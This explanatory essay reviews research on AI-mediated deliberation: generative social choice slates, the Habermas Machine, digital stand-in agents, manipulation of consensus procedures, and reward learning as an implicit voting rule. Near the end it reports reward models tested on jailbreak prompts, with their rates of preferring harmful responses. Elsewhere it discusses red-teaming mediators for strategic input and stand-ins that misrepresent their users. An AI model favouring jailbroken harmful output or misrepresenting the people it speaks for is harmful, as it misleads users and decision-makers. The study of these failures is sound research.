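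Equal assignment makes the slate reflect how common each view is. With 100 people and a slate of five, each statement is assigned to 20 people. If 60 people want to keep the speed limits and 40 want to lower them, the slate needs three statements for keeping them and two for lowering them. With only one "lower" statement, the other 20 people on that side could demand another. This guarantee gives a large enough minority a text of its own, whereas the veto rules for a single statement protect a minority from a text it strongly dislikes. But a view that only 15 of the 100 people hold has no guaranteed place on the slate.

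Fish and colleagues assume that each statement expresses a whole viewpoint and that each person needs one good match. They argue that letting several statements each partly represent a person would lead to slates of vague, inoffensive text.

### Does the guarantee survive in a large group?

The guarantee assumes perfect answers, and a generative query may have to take everyone's opinion into account. But a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once and may overlook parts of a long prompt. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query can cover at most an eighth of the participants, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the size of the group in the worst case.

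Those proofs use artificial populations in which almost any handful of people has a statement that only they like. Real opinions are probably more orderly. Fish and colleagues measure the disorder with a number *d*, the VC dimension from learning theory. It is the size of the largest set of people for whom every possible subset has a statement that only its members like above some threshold. When *d* is finite, the model can read random samples of people, and a sample size proportional to

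k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ))

is enough, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. This doesn't depend on the number of participants, so in principle the method works for a whole country. But for five statements, a *d* of 4 and a 5% chance of failure, the expression is already about 5,400, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The result is more useful for a national consultation than for a town meeting, where the sample would include everyone anyway.

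### Did people feel represented by the slate?

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They asked 100 US residents to write about their views and rate five example statements. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered both kinds of query. Its predictions of ratings it had not seen were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The model was worse at finding people who might agree on a text, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm instead and had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster.

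A new sample of 100 people then rated the five statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written in response to a single request containing all the opinions. The scale ran from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). The researchers assigned each statement to 20 people in the way that gave the highest average rating:

| Rating of assigned statement | Slate from the full method | Slate from a single request |
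|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" | 30 people | 28 people |
| Below "well" | 1 person | 3 people |
| Mean | 5.31 | 5.15 |

84 of the 100 people felt that one of the five statements captured their view excellently or exceptionally. This is good evidence that five statements can represent most Americans' views on abortion. It is weaker evidence for the method, because 78 people felt the same about a statement from the single request. GPT-4o may already have learned the main positions in such a familiar debate in training.

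The 84% also differs from endorsement of a consensus statement. The researchers matched each person to a statement after seeing the ratings. People usually disliked much of the rest, and the mean rating over all ten statements was only 2.74. The slate succeeded by giving opposing camps different texts, three clearly in favour of abortion rights and one clearly against.

To test the guarantee, Fish and colleagues looked for coalitions that would prefer a statement from the other slate. The largest had five members when they tested their own slate and nine when they tested the single-request slate, but breaking the guarantee would take 20. The test covered only the five statements on the other slate, so it can't rule out a violation involving a statement on neither slate.

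### What did the 2025 version change?

The *Generative Social Choice* sequel (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a word budget. If 80 people have 160 words between them, each person controls two words, and ten people who agree can claim a 20-word statement. Small minorities that would have had no claim to one of five long statements can now get a short one.

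The new guarantee also allows for the model's mistakes. Suppose its predicted ratings can be off by one point, and its drafts attract only half as many supporters as the best possible draft. The guarantee then covers only coalitions of twice the normal size whose members would all gain more than two points. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the method can't do much better with queries this inaccurate. Two points is a lot on a six-point scale, so accurate predictions matter a great deal.

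They built a system called PROSE, which needs only some text from each person and a word limit. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 people in a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. This table gives the average score, from 1 to 6, for how well people's assigned statements matched their views:

| Data | PROSE | Single request with everyone's text | Single request with only the topic |
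|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, balanced ratings | 3.42 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control reviews, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Obesity drug reviews | 3.39 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

PROSE had the highest average each time. It also beat a version with five statements of unlimited length, even though that version's slates were two to three times as long. But on the obesity drug, a prompt that included no reviews came close to PROSE, and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.053). A model can apparently guess much of what people say on a familiar subject. Without the text, it did worst on Bowling Green, where the suggestions were local.

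GPT-4o, rather than the people who had written the texts, produced all of these scores. It used a slower method than the one PROSE uses to predict preferences. Boehmer and colleagues report a relatively low correlation between the two methods' predictions. This reduces the risk that PROSE was optimising for its own test, but at least one of the methods must predict people's preferences poorly. PROSE still needs a human trial like the one the earlier method had.

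It also takes a lot of time and compute. Each slate took 31 to 65 minutes and 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens to represent at most 80 people. Newer models will be faster, but Boehmer and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's drafts got worse when it had to combine too many differing opinions.

### Can a model take part on a person's behalf?

A slate gives people less to read, but they still have to take part. Delegation is meant to remove that requirement by giving each person a digital representative, a model that contributes for them.

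Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, ask what would make such a stand-in a good one. It need not use the person's words, because many differences in wording have no effect on the result. Their test is whether the group's final statement would be as good for the participants, on average, as if the person had taken part:

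E[gᵢ(final statement) with the stand-in] ≈ E[gᵢ(final statement) with the person],

where gᵢ measures how much participant *i* benefits from the statement.

The researchers used data from 2,290 participants in Habermas Machine sessions and fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla to stand in for participants by writing critiques. The models predicted each person's critique from the question, the person's own opinion and the draft statement. The researchers tested them on 462 people whose data they had kept out of training.

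In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model, with 30 billion parameters, generated a response that agreed with the draft and included the same warning. The response from the smaller one, with 1 billion, only praised the draft for capturing the nuances. Without fine-tuning, both models generated responses that questioned whether there should be such a tax at all.

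Jarrett and colleagues then gave the stand-ins' critiques to the Habermas Machine. When fine-tuned stand-ins replaced some or all of the group, the predicted agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all. Stand-ins without fine-tuning did clearly worse. But a reward model made these predictions, and no participant judged the critiques or the resulting statements.

The test may also be too easy for an individual stand-in. When the researchers replaced only one person, a second language model used as a judge found little difference between good and bad stand-ins. The researchers attribute this to their observation that critiques that differ sharply from the rest have little effect on the machine's output. A stand-in for a lone dissenter could misrepresent that person and still pass, because the real critique would also have had little effect. Jarrett and colleagues intended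 their models for simulations and say the models should not replace people in real decisions.

Habermolt's agents also write opinions and rank statements. They keep notes from their interviews with users and can join new discussions on their own, at intervals the users set. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations, or about 15 opinions per agent, which is more than most people would write themselves.

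Low and colleagues haven't directly measured how well the agents match their users, but their indirect evidence is worrying. They scored how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, with 1 being the most similar. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same four words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that the model's default answers were replacing the users' views. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

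Mistakes that the stand-ins share matter more as the group grows. If a thousand stand-ins make unrelated mistakes, many of the mistakes will cancel out. But if they all lean the same way because they run on similar models, adding more stand-ins only makes a wrong result look better supported.

Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's notes also doesn't change what it has already written in other discussions, so users with the most active agents have the most to check. A simple test of fidelity would be to have users write their own opinion and ranking before seeing their agent's, then compare the two.

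### One text, a slate or a map?

Even with delegation, the organisers have to decide what the group should produce. Suppose 1,000 residents discuss speed limits. Six hundred want to keep them, 250 want lower limits near schools, and 150 want lower limits everywhere.

A single text might keep most limits, lower them near schools and promise better enforcement. The council could adopt it directly, which is the main advantage of a consensus statement. But its readers couldn't tell that 150 people wanted much more, or whether the 600 were enthusiastic or merely tolerated it.

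From a slate of five statements, the council would learn which positions people hold and roughly how common they are. Three statements would go to the 600 and one to 200 of those concerned about schools. The fifth would have to serve both the other 50 and the 150, who are too few to claim their own statement. If the limit were 200 words instead of five statements, the 150 could claim 30 words. Either way, the council would still have to choose between the positions or find a compromise.

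If somebody had submitted the idea of lower limits near schools, a Polis map could show that it has support in every cluster. The map could also show where opinion is most divided and which camps unexpectedly agree on enforcement. The council would get a list of promising points, but it would not learn how they fit together, what they would cost or whether people would accept them as a package.

| | Consensus statement | Slate | Map |
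|---|---|---|---|
| What the group can do with it | adopt it as a common position | show others the range of its views | find points to discuss further |
| What participants do | write opinions and critiques, rank drafts | write opinions | vote on short statements |
| Who may be left out | people who lost the vote | groups too small to claim a statement | people whose statements few others see |
| What remains to be done | check that it says enough to act on | choose or compromise | draft a policy |

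Organisers can also combine these methods. Austria's climate assembly in 2022 ran five Polis conversations alongside its meetings, so more than 5,000 people could contribute while a much smaller group deliberated. A consultation could use a map to find the disputed points and a slate to set out the main positions, then ask a small representative group to work on one text. If that group were the size DeepMind tested, it could use the Habermas Machine. The public would still need a chance to reject the result, since agreement among five people, or among a thousand stand-ins, doesn't show that everyone else accepts it.

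## Is acceptance a good test of consensus?

Even a statement that everyone accepts may not be worth much. People may accept it because it commits them to nothing, or because they share a mistaken belief. Some may have exaggerated their opinions to shift the text in their favor. Several critics argue that a text built from separate submissions lacks what deliberation is meant to provide, however many people endorse it.

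### Statements that commit nobody

Suppose five residents rate two statements about speed limits on the seven-point scale. The council is choosing among four policies: no change, lower limits near schools, lower limits in all towns, and lower limits everywhere.

| Statement | Ratings | Mean | Policies it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Speed limits should keep people safe, keep journeys practical and reflect local conditions." | 6, 6, 6, 5, 6 | 5.8 | 4 of 4 |
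| "The council should lower the limit near every school and leave other limits alone." | 7, 6, 5, 5, 3 | 5.2 | 1 of 4 |

The vague statement has a higher mean rating and a higher minimum rating, and it wins head to head 2–1 with two ties. But the council could adopt any of the four policies and claim to be following the statement. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because it would correctly predict that people prefer the vague statement.

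Counting the policies a text rules out is a crude measure of its content, and the result depends on who lists the policies, but organisers could do it before any vote. The nearest thing to such a measurement on a real system is the readiness score from the Habermolt website. Two AI judges there gave statements from a single request only 1.8 and 1.4 out of 5.

A related problem is losing what particular members said. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes an "erasure" score for this:

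Erasure = Σ sal(x) × (1 − max sim(c, x)).

The sum covers every critique *x* that the process flagged as important, and sal(x) is that critique's weight. Max sim(c, x) is the similarity, computed from text embeddings, between the critique and the closest clause *c* in the statement. If three critiques each have a weight of 1 and their closest clauses score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the erasure is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.0, mostly from the third critique.

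This would catch some omissions, but embeddings measure topic better than agreement. "We should lower the limit" and "We should not lower the limit" may score as very similar, so a statement that rejected a critique could count as preserving it. Zaghouani offers the score as part of a blueprint for others to test. The score would need to be checked against people's own judgement of whether the statement kept their point.

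The DeepMind systems' statements aren't always vague. The 2022 model's statement on smoking proposed a ban in public places but not in the home, and three of the four participants agreed with it. Outside raters also found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators. But both systems were working with small groups, and Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

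The best defence of a vague statement is that it may be accurate. If the residents agree on nothing more specific, a more specific statement would misreport their views. The council should then treat the vague statement as a sign that the group hasn't settled the question.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

The DeepMind systems don't check whether a statement is true. Tessler and colleagues deliberately left fact-checking out of the Habermas Machine, prioritizing combining opinions fairly over evaluating their substance. In the 2022 study, for example, the speed-limit statement linked driving too fast to fuel efficiency and pollution. Participants would presumably have rated the statement the same if that link had been a popular myth.

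One might hope that groups correct their members' errors. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, recall a famous case that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, based on about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. They prove that the median becomes more accurate as a group grows if three conditions hold:

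- the members judge independently of one another;
- they are all equally reliable;
- each is more likely than not to avoid guessing too high, and more likely than not to avoid guessing too low.

The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no questions, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century. If each member has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of five is right about 68% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. If each member has only a 40% chance, those figures fall to about 32% and 2%, so the larger group is more likely to be wrong.

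Dietrich and List call their conditions very unrealistic, and these conditions fit consensus writing particularly badly. People who follow the same news tend to make the same mistakes, and members who have read the same group statement no longer judge independently. The Habermas Machine's vote also selects the text that people like best, and how much they like a text may have little to do with its accuracy.

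The natural remedy is for participants to learn about the issue before a statement is drafted. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly heard from a range of experts, and deliberative polls give participants balanced briefing material. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant could answer factual questions using vetted documents or web searches. They also suggest letting participants attach sourced corrections to one another's claims, as users do in Community Notes on the social network X, with a system like the Habermas Machine selecting the notes that win broad agreement. That last step would have the same problem, because a group that shares a misconception may reject the note that corrects it.

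A fact-checker also has power over the result. Tessler and colleagues warn of "cooking the books" by silencing minority views in the name of quality. Showing members which claims are disputed before they vote would probably be safer than removing those claims from the draft.

With a large group, a statement may also misreport what the members think or include views the model made up. These factual errors are hard to find when the text has to be checked against 1,000 opinions. Tessler and colleagues point to earlier research in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries.

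### Agreement without discussion

Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they named their machine after Habermas because he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. In his theory, people who make a claim in a discussion take on a duty to defend it with reasons. A rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as a participant in rational discussion. In such a discussion, anyone must be able to join in and challenge any claim, and people must agree only because of the better argument.

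Habermas also distinguishes between a consensus, which everyone accepts for the same reasons, and a compromise, which the parties accept for different reasons. Endorsement ratings can't distinguish the two. One resident might rate the school speed-limit statement 6 because it protects children, and another might give it the same rating because it leaves limits in the rest of the town unchanged. That is a compromise in Habermas's sense, and their agreement could end if the council later proposed to extend the lower limits.

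Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) starts from this theory. Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but argues that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality the machine is based on. Zaghouani sees the central worry as being that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another.

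Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, accuse DeepMind of misreading Habermas. In their reading, he treats consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion and does not want deliberation organised around producing it. Their reading may be closer to DeepMind's than they suggest. People who argue sincerely have to suppose that agreement is possible, but that doesn't mean an organiser should judge a discussion by how much agreement it produces.

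They also argue that such tools depoliticise public decisions, resulting in what they call "deliberation without citizens". In their view, political conflict needs parties, unions and social movements that can challenge those in power. They say these tools instead collect opinions from isolated individuals and reduce disagreement to a technical problem, while a large technology company gains influence over the process.

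Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, develops the argument by criticizing the machine's design for putting too much weight on agreement, keeping participation private, and reducing people to writing and evaluating opinions. A language model also generated most of the questions, which Palomo Hernández describes as letting the AI system define the political agenda.

Some of these criticisms apply less to the machine than to its setting. An organiser who used it in a real assembly could choose the questions. Much of the criticism about isolated individuals also applies to ordinary citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot and represent no organisation. Oleart and Palomo Hernández criticise those assemblies on the same grounds. But the criticism about privacy does apply to the machine itself, because its participants never have to answer one another.

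In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra makes this complaint testable. He points out that the 2024 study didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another, and argues that without this we can't tell real engagement from an "illusion of consensus". Tessler and colleagues' surveys after the sessions partly answer him. Participants frequently reported learning about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. But these are participants' own impressions of the process, and they don't show whether people's attitudes to their opponents changed.

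Their main reply is that common ground can be less than full agreement. They borrow the term from linguistics, where it refers to what people accept for the sake of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A statement could therefore take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and serve as the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. They also stress that the machine's texts are proposals within a larger democratic process, and that people can revise or reject them.

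This is a good answer to the charge that the machine must hide conflict, and Zaghouani's blueprint would require every draft to name the conflicts that remain. But naming conflicts makes acceptance harder to interpret. All five members could give the statement "Some of us want lower speed limits and others don't" a 7 without agreeing on any policy. Their ratings would then measure whether the statement accurately summarizes the group's views.

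The reply about the larger process also depends on what officials do with the text. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves as well as for the decisions they produce, so automating them loses something even if the result is good. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions and use them to support informal public debate, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. On this view, a consensus statement could help start that debate but should never replace a vote.

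### Can a machine resolve Fishkin's trilemma?

The dispute about discussion also matters for the claim that AI could make deliberation both large and fair. Fishkin's trilemma is the difficulty of combining mass participation, political equality and thoughtful deliberation. Tessler and colleagues consider what a machine mediator could do for each of these goals.

They consider equality in each part of the system. The voting rule should treat members fairly, and the reward model should predict everyone's preferences equally well, which is doubtful for people who write in non-standard English. The drafts should also cover the range of opinion, but the Habermas Machine had no mechanism for this beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

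On participation, they note that the amount of text a leading model can read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. They also propose working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for agreement among the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten results. Members could inspect the text at every level, which is an advantage over a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

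Layers can distort the result, however. If 100 people share a concern and one of them sits at each table, all 100 tables might drop it. And if the majority decided at every level, 216 people could decide for all 1,000 if they were six of the ten members at six of the ten tables in each of six of the ten clusters. Random seating makes this kind of minority control very unlikely, but it makes losing a shared concern more likely.

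Tessler and colleagues mostly propose to support deliberation through additions, such as the factual assistant and a coach who helps people express their views. So the machine itself mainly helps with equality and participation. It eases the trilemma if private writing, reading and criticism count as deliberation; otherwise it just gives up some deliberation in exchange for scale.

### Exaggerated opinions

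Members may also misreport their views to influence the result. Suppose five members each name the speed limit they want in towns: 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 mph. Both the average and the median are 30. If the member who wants 20 claims to want 5, the average falls to 27, closer to what that member wants, but the median stays at 30. That member could change the median only by naming a limit above 30, which would raise it. Dietrich and List show that when a group is choosing a single number, nobody can move the median towards their own view by misreporting it.

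This protection disappears when a group uses ratings to choose between statements. Here three members rate statements A and B, and member 1 prefers A:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4.33 | 4 |
| B, honest ratings | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4.67 | 5 |
| B, if member 1 exaggerates | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3.33 | 3 |

With honest ratings, B wins on both measures. Member 1 can make A win on both by giving B a 1. This doesn't contradict the result about medians, which applies to people who want the final number to match their own judgement. Member 1 has moved B's median away from an honest 5, but cares only about which statement wins.

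Rankings prevent members from exaggerating how strongly they prefer an option, but members can still misreport the order. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, applies to rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, then either one voter always decides the result or a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

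Members can also gain by lying about their rankings under the Schulze method. In the earlier example of a cycle, three members ranked the statements P, Q, R; two ranked them Q, R, P; and two ranked them R, P, Q. P won. If the two members who ranked Q first put R first instead, R wins with four of the seven first places, and both of them prefer R to P. If only one of them lies, R ties with P.

The theorem proves only that opportunities exist, not that they are common or easy to spot. The two members had to know how the others would vote, but members of a Habermas Machine group never see one another's opinions. The theorem also assumes that any ranking is possible. If the drafts lie on a line from "keep the limits" to "lower them" and everyone prefers drafts closer to their own position, the Schulze method picks the middle member's favourite. Claiming a more extreme position then doesn't help,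 because it doesn't change who is in the middle.

The drafting stage is probably easier to influence than the vote. In the simulated elections, members submit paragraphs instead of rankings, and those paragraphs affect both the drafts and the predicted votes. Gibbard's version of the theorem also covers procedures without ballots, but it assumes that chance plays no part, whereas the machine samples its drafts at random. In DeepMind's analysis, a statement's position was close to a weighted average of the members' positions, and a member can pull an average toward their own view by exaggerating it. If three opinions score 0.2 and two score 0.8, equal weights give 0.44. If one of the two members at 0.8 instead writes an opinion that scores 1.0, the result rises to 0.48. But Jarrett and colleagues observed that critiques far from the rest had little effect on the machine's output, so a member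 who exaggerates too much may lose influence.

Statements with several connected parts make full protection impossible. Suppose three members vote separately on each part:

| | Enforce limits more strictly? | Does that require more police? | Hire more police? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

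Each member's views are consistent, but the majority's text contradicts itself. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more issues are linked like this, no rule can accept every consistent set of views, treat all members alike and all positions alike, always give a consistent result, and leave nobody an opportunity to manipulate that result by misreporting their views. A mediator that writes coherent paragraphs therefore carries some risk of manipulation.

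The size of the risk remains unclear. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere opinions, and in January 2026 they still listed strategic input as an open problem. They called for red teaming, in which testers try to manipulate a system, and noted that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. The DeepMind sessions provide little evidence about the risk, because nothing depended on the result and participants had little reason to exaggerate. Researchers could test it by paying some members according to how close the final statement comes to their position, then comparing their opinions and influence with those of members paid a flat fee.

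### Helping people think before they talk

AI can also support deliberation without writing the group's text. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT, reports an experiment with 1,173 people in the United States, divided into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies in a live text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or police use of live facial recognition.

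Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes in one of three ways. Some talked to a chatbot built on Gemma 4, an open Google model. It asked them to explain their view, to separate what they knew from what they assumed, and to imagine how an opponent might reason. The researchers instructed it to stay neutral. Others answered written questions on the same points, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

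The researchers then scored each discussion on the Discourse Quality Index, a scale based on Habermas's ideas about good discussion. It gives credit for justifying claims, respecting counterarguments and trying to build consensus, among other things. The table gives the differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | All groups | Groups with opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against video | 0.31 | 0.38 |
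| Chatbot against written questions | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Written questions against video | no detectable difference | 0.08 (not significant) |

The first figure means about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. The benefit came from the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start, and preparation made no detectable difference in the other 88.

The chatbot doesn't seem to have changed people's views more than they would have changed otherwise. Overall, views shifted by about 0.7 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in all three conditions, although more of that shift came before the discussion for people who used the chatbot. They also reported slightly more empathy for opponents than people who had answered the written questions. Written reflection alone left people with somewhat more extreme views than the video did, so asking people to think wasn't enough by itself.

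Gemma 4 also scored the discussions, which is a weakness because people who had just practised with the chatbot may have picked up habits that the same model rates highly. The researchers report that its scores agreed well with those of a second Google model and with human checks of 108 messages, but human scoring of whole discussions would be more convincing. Everyone in a group also had the same preparation, which is unlikely in a real public debate.

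The experiment didn't compare a chatbot used before a discussion with a mediator that writes statements, so it doesn't show that the chatbot works better. It does fit the position of Enríquez and colleagues, who want AI to support people's reflection and exchange without reaching conclusions for them. It also avoids Palomo Hernández's complaint about privacy, since the participants still had to give their reasons to one another. But the groups didn't produce a text that anybody could adopt, so an organiser who needs one would still have to find a person or a machine to write it.

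## What does this teach an AI system about human values?

The personalised reward model is the part of the DeepMind systems that comes closest to learning about people, but it only predicts how much the writer of a given paragraph will say they agree with a statement.

Knowing that a person agrees with a statement is less than knowing what they value. The model gets no information about why they agree, or whether they would still agree a week later. It also reads one opinion at a time, so it can't identify a value that might underlie both a person's view on speed limits and their view on taxes.

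Even so, it preserves disagreements that pooled ratings hide. Suppose residents of two towns choose between answer X, which defends the present speed limits, and answer Y, which argues for lower ones. In the indifferent town, everyone picks more or less at random. In the divided town, half the residents pick X 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. The table shows how far a reward model would score X above Y:

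| Residents | Choose X | Gap from pooled ratings | Gap given each person's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent town, everyone | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Divided town, supporters of present limits | 90% | 0 | +2.2 |
| Divided town, supporters of lower limits | 10% | 0 | −2.2 |

Pooling the comparisons gives the same result for both towns because X wins half of them in each. A reward model that takes the opinions as input separates the two camps, so an organiser can look for a third answer that both would accept.

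Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that the choices alone can't distinguish these two towns if each person makes only one comparison. Two comparisons per person can be enough under some conditions. The written opinion supplies similar information, but only if it mentions whatever divides people. If two residents write the same paragraph but only one of them drives for a living, the model still has to average over the difference.

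### Ordinary training as a hidden vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed this averaging in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that standard training on pairwise choices ranks responses by Borda count, which here is a response's average chance of being preferred to another response.

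The proof is short. Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer response y to response z, with a response tying against itself. When the reward model fits the data as well as possible, every response y satisfies

average over z of P(y, z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda count of y. The right side is the same strictly increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

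Suppose 100 people rank three chatbot answers about speed limits. Fifty-five put "keep all limits" first, then "lower them near schools", then "lower them everywhere". The other 45 put "lower them near schools" first, then "lower them everywhere", then "keep all limits".

| Answer | Average share who prefer it to another answer | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all limits | 55% | 0 |
| Lower them near schools | 72.5% | 0.53 |
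| Lower them everywhere | 22.5% | −0.99 |

The answer about schools gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer to keep the limits. From these rewards, the model would predict that 63% of people choose "near schools" over "keep", but the true figure is 45%.

Many people would be happy with that winner. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and that its critics think it favours bland ones. Ordinary preference training is therefore already a kind of search for consensus, although the raters aren't asked to look for one.

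The method also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms students who need the money. Users' choices between responses would be the same if the poorer students had only a mild interest in the grant, so no method can always work out from such choices which response would do people the most good on average.

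The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models have to generalise, and Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which a simple reward model ranks a response below one that every rater liked less. The result also depends on how the data is prepared. Many developers replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which produces the Copeland rule, a ranking by the number of head-to-head contests won. In the example, "keep all limits" wins both of its contests and would now come first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a result that training respects majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The winning answer therefore depends on the voting rule as well as the raters' views, and a developer may choose that rule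 without realising it.

Developers can at least detect hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which people had judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A model trained on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness data 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. They then trained a version that estimates a range of possible scores for each response, and judged responses by the bottom of that range. This lowered the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method didn't require knowing which criterion a rater had used.

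### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

If training is going to involve a vote anyway, developers could choose the rule openly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue for this. They want developers to use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. They sketch several designs:

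- A jury ranks the possible responses to each prompt, an explicit voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking.
- A model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. The developer simulates a representative sample of people and combines their predicted ratings into the reward.
- The system skips this training altogether. For each user's prompt, it generates many responses, simulates a vote by a representative sample and returns the winner.

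The last design is close to running the Habermas Machine's simulated election for every reply. Conitzer and colleagues compare this family of designs to the 2022 DeepMind model. It would take a lot of computation, since 16 responses and 1,000 simulated people would require 16,000 predictions per reply. It would also have to rely on people's general characteristics, since nobody has written an opinion on every possible prompt.

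Later researchers have tried to fix specific faults in standard training. Halpern and colleagues describe a version that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, because the Borda count is sensitive to copies. Another approach is to train several reward models whose combined choices reproduce the split among raters, such as 70–30.

A third, called Nash learning from human feedback, replaces the single score with a search for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. One way to judge such methods is to divide the best average benefit a model could have delivered by the average benefit it did deliver. When people reliably choose what they like better, the worst-case ratio is at least about twice as high for standard training as for Nash learning, and no method that uses only one anonymous comparison per person can have a lower worst-case ratio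 than Nash learning.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims instead for a model whose behaviour reflects the population's views proportionally. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that changing the training formula changes the voting rule, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the point to every method of learning from preferences. Much of this work is theoretical. It clarifies the choices developers face, but there is little evidence on whether the public would prefer a model trained by one rule to one trained by another.

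### Agreed text as training material

A developer can also ask the public for written rules and train a model on the ones that people accept. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in the Polis project with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Axios covered the experiment in October 2023 in *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people*, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account.

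The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match on race because the recruiting company didn't track it. They also screened out people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI, after pilot participants had submitted confused or irrelevant rules.

Participants used Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. The organisers supplied 21 rules to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing list. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a rule. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

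The organisers then made a series of choices:

1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, meaningless, off-topic or technically infeasible. This left 275.
2. Polis divided the voters into two opinion groups, and the organisers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which rewards support in both groups.
3. They took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own list. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it.
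4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

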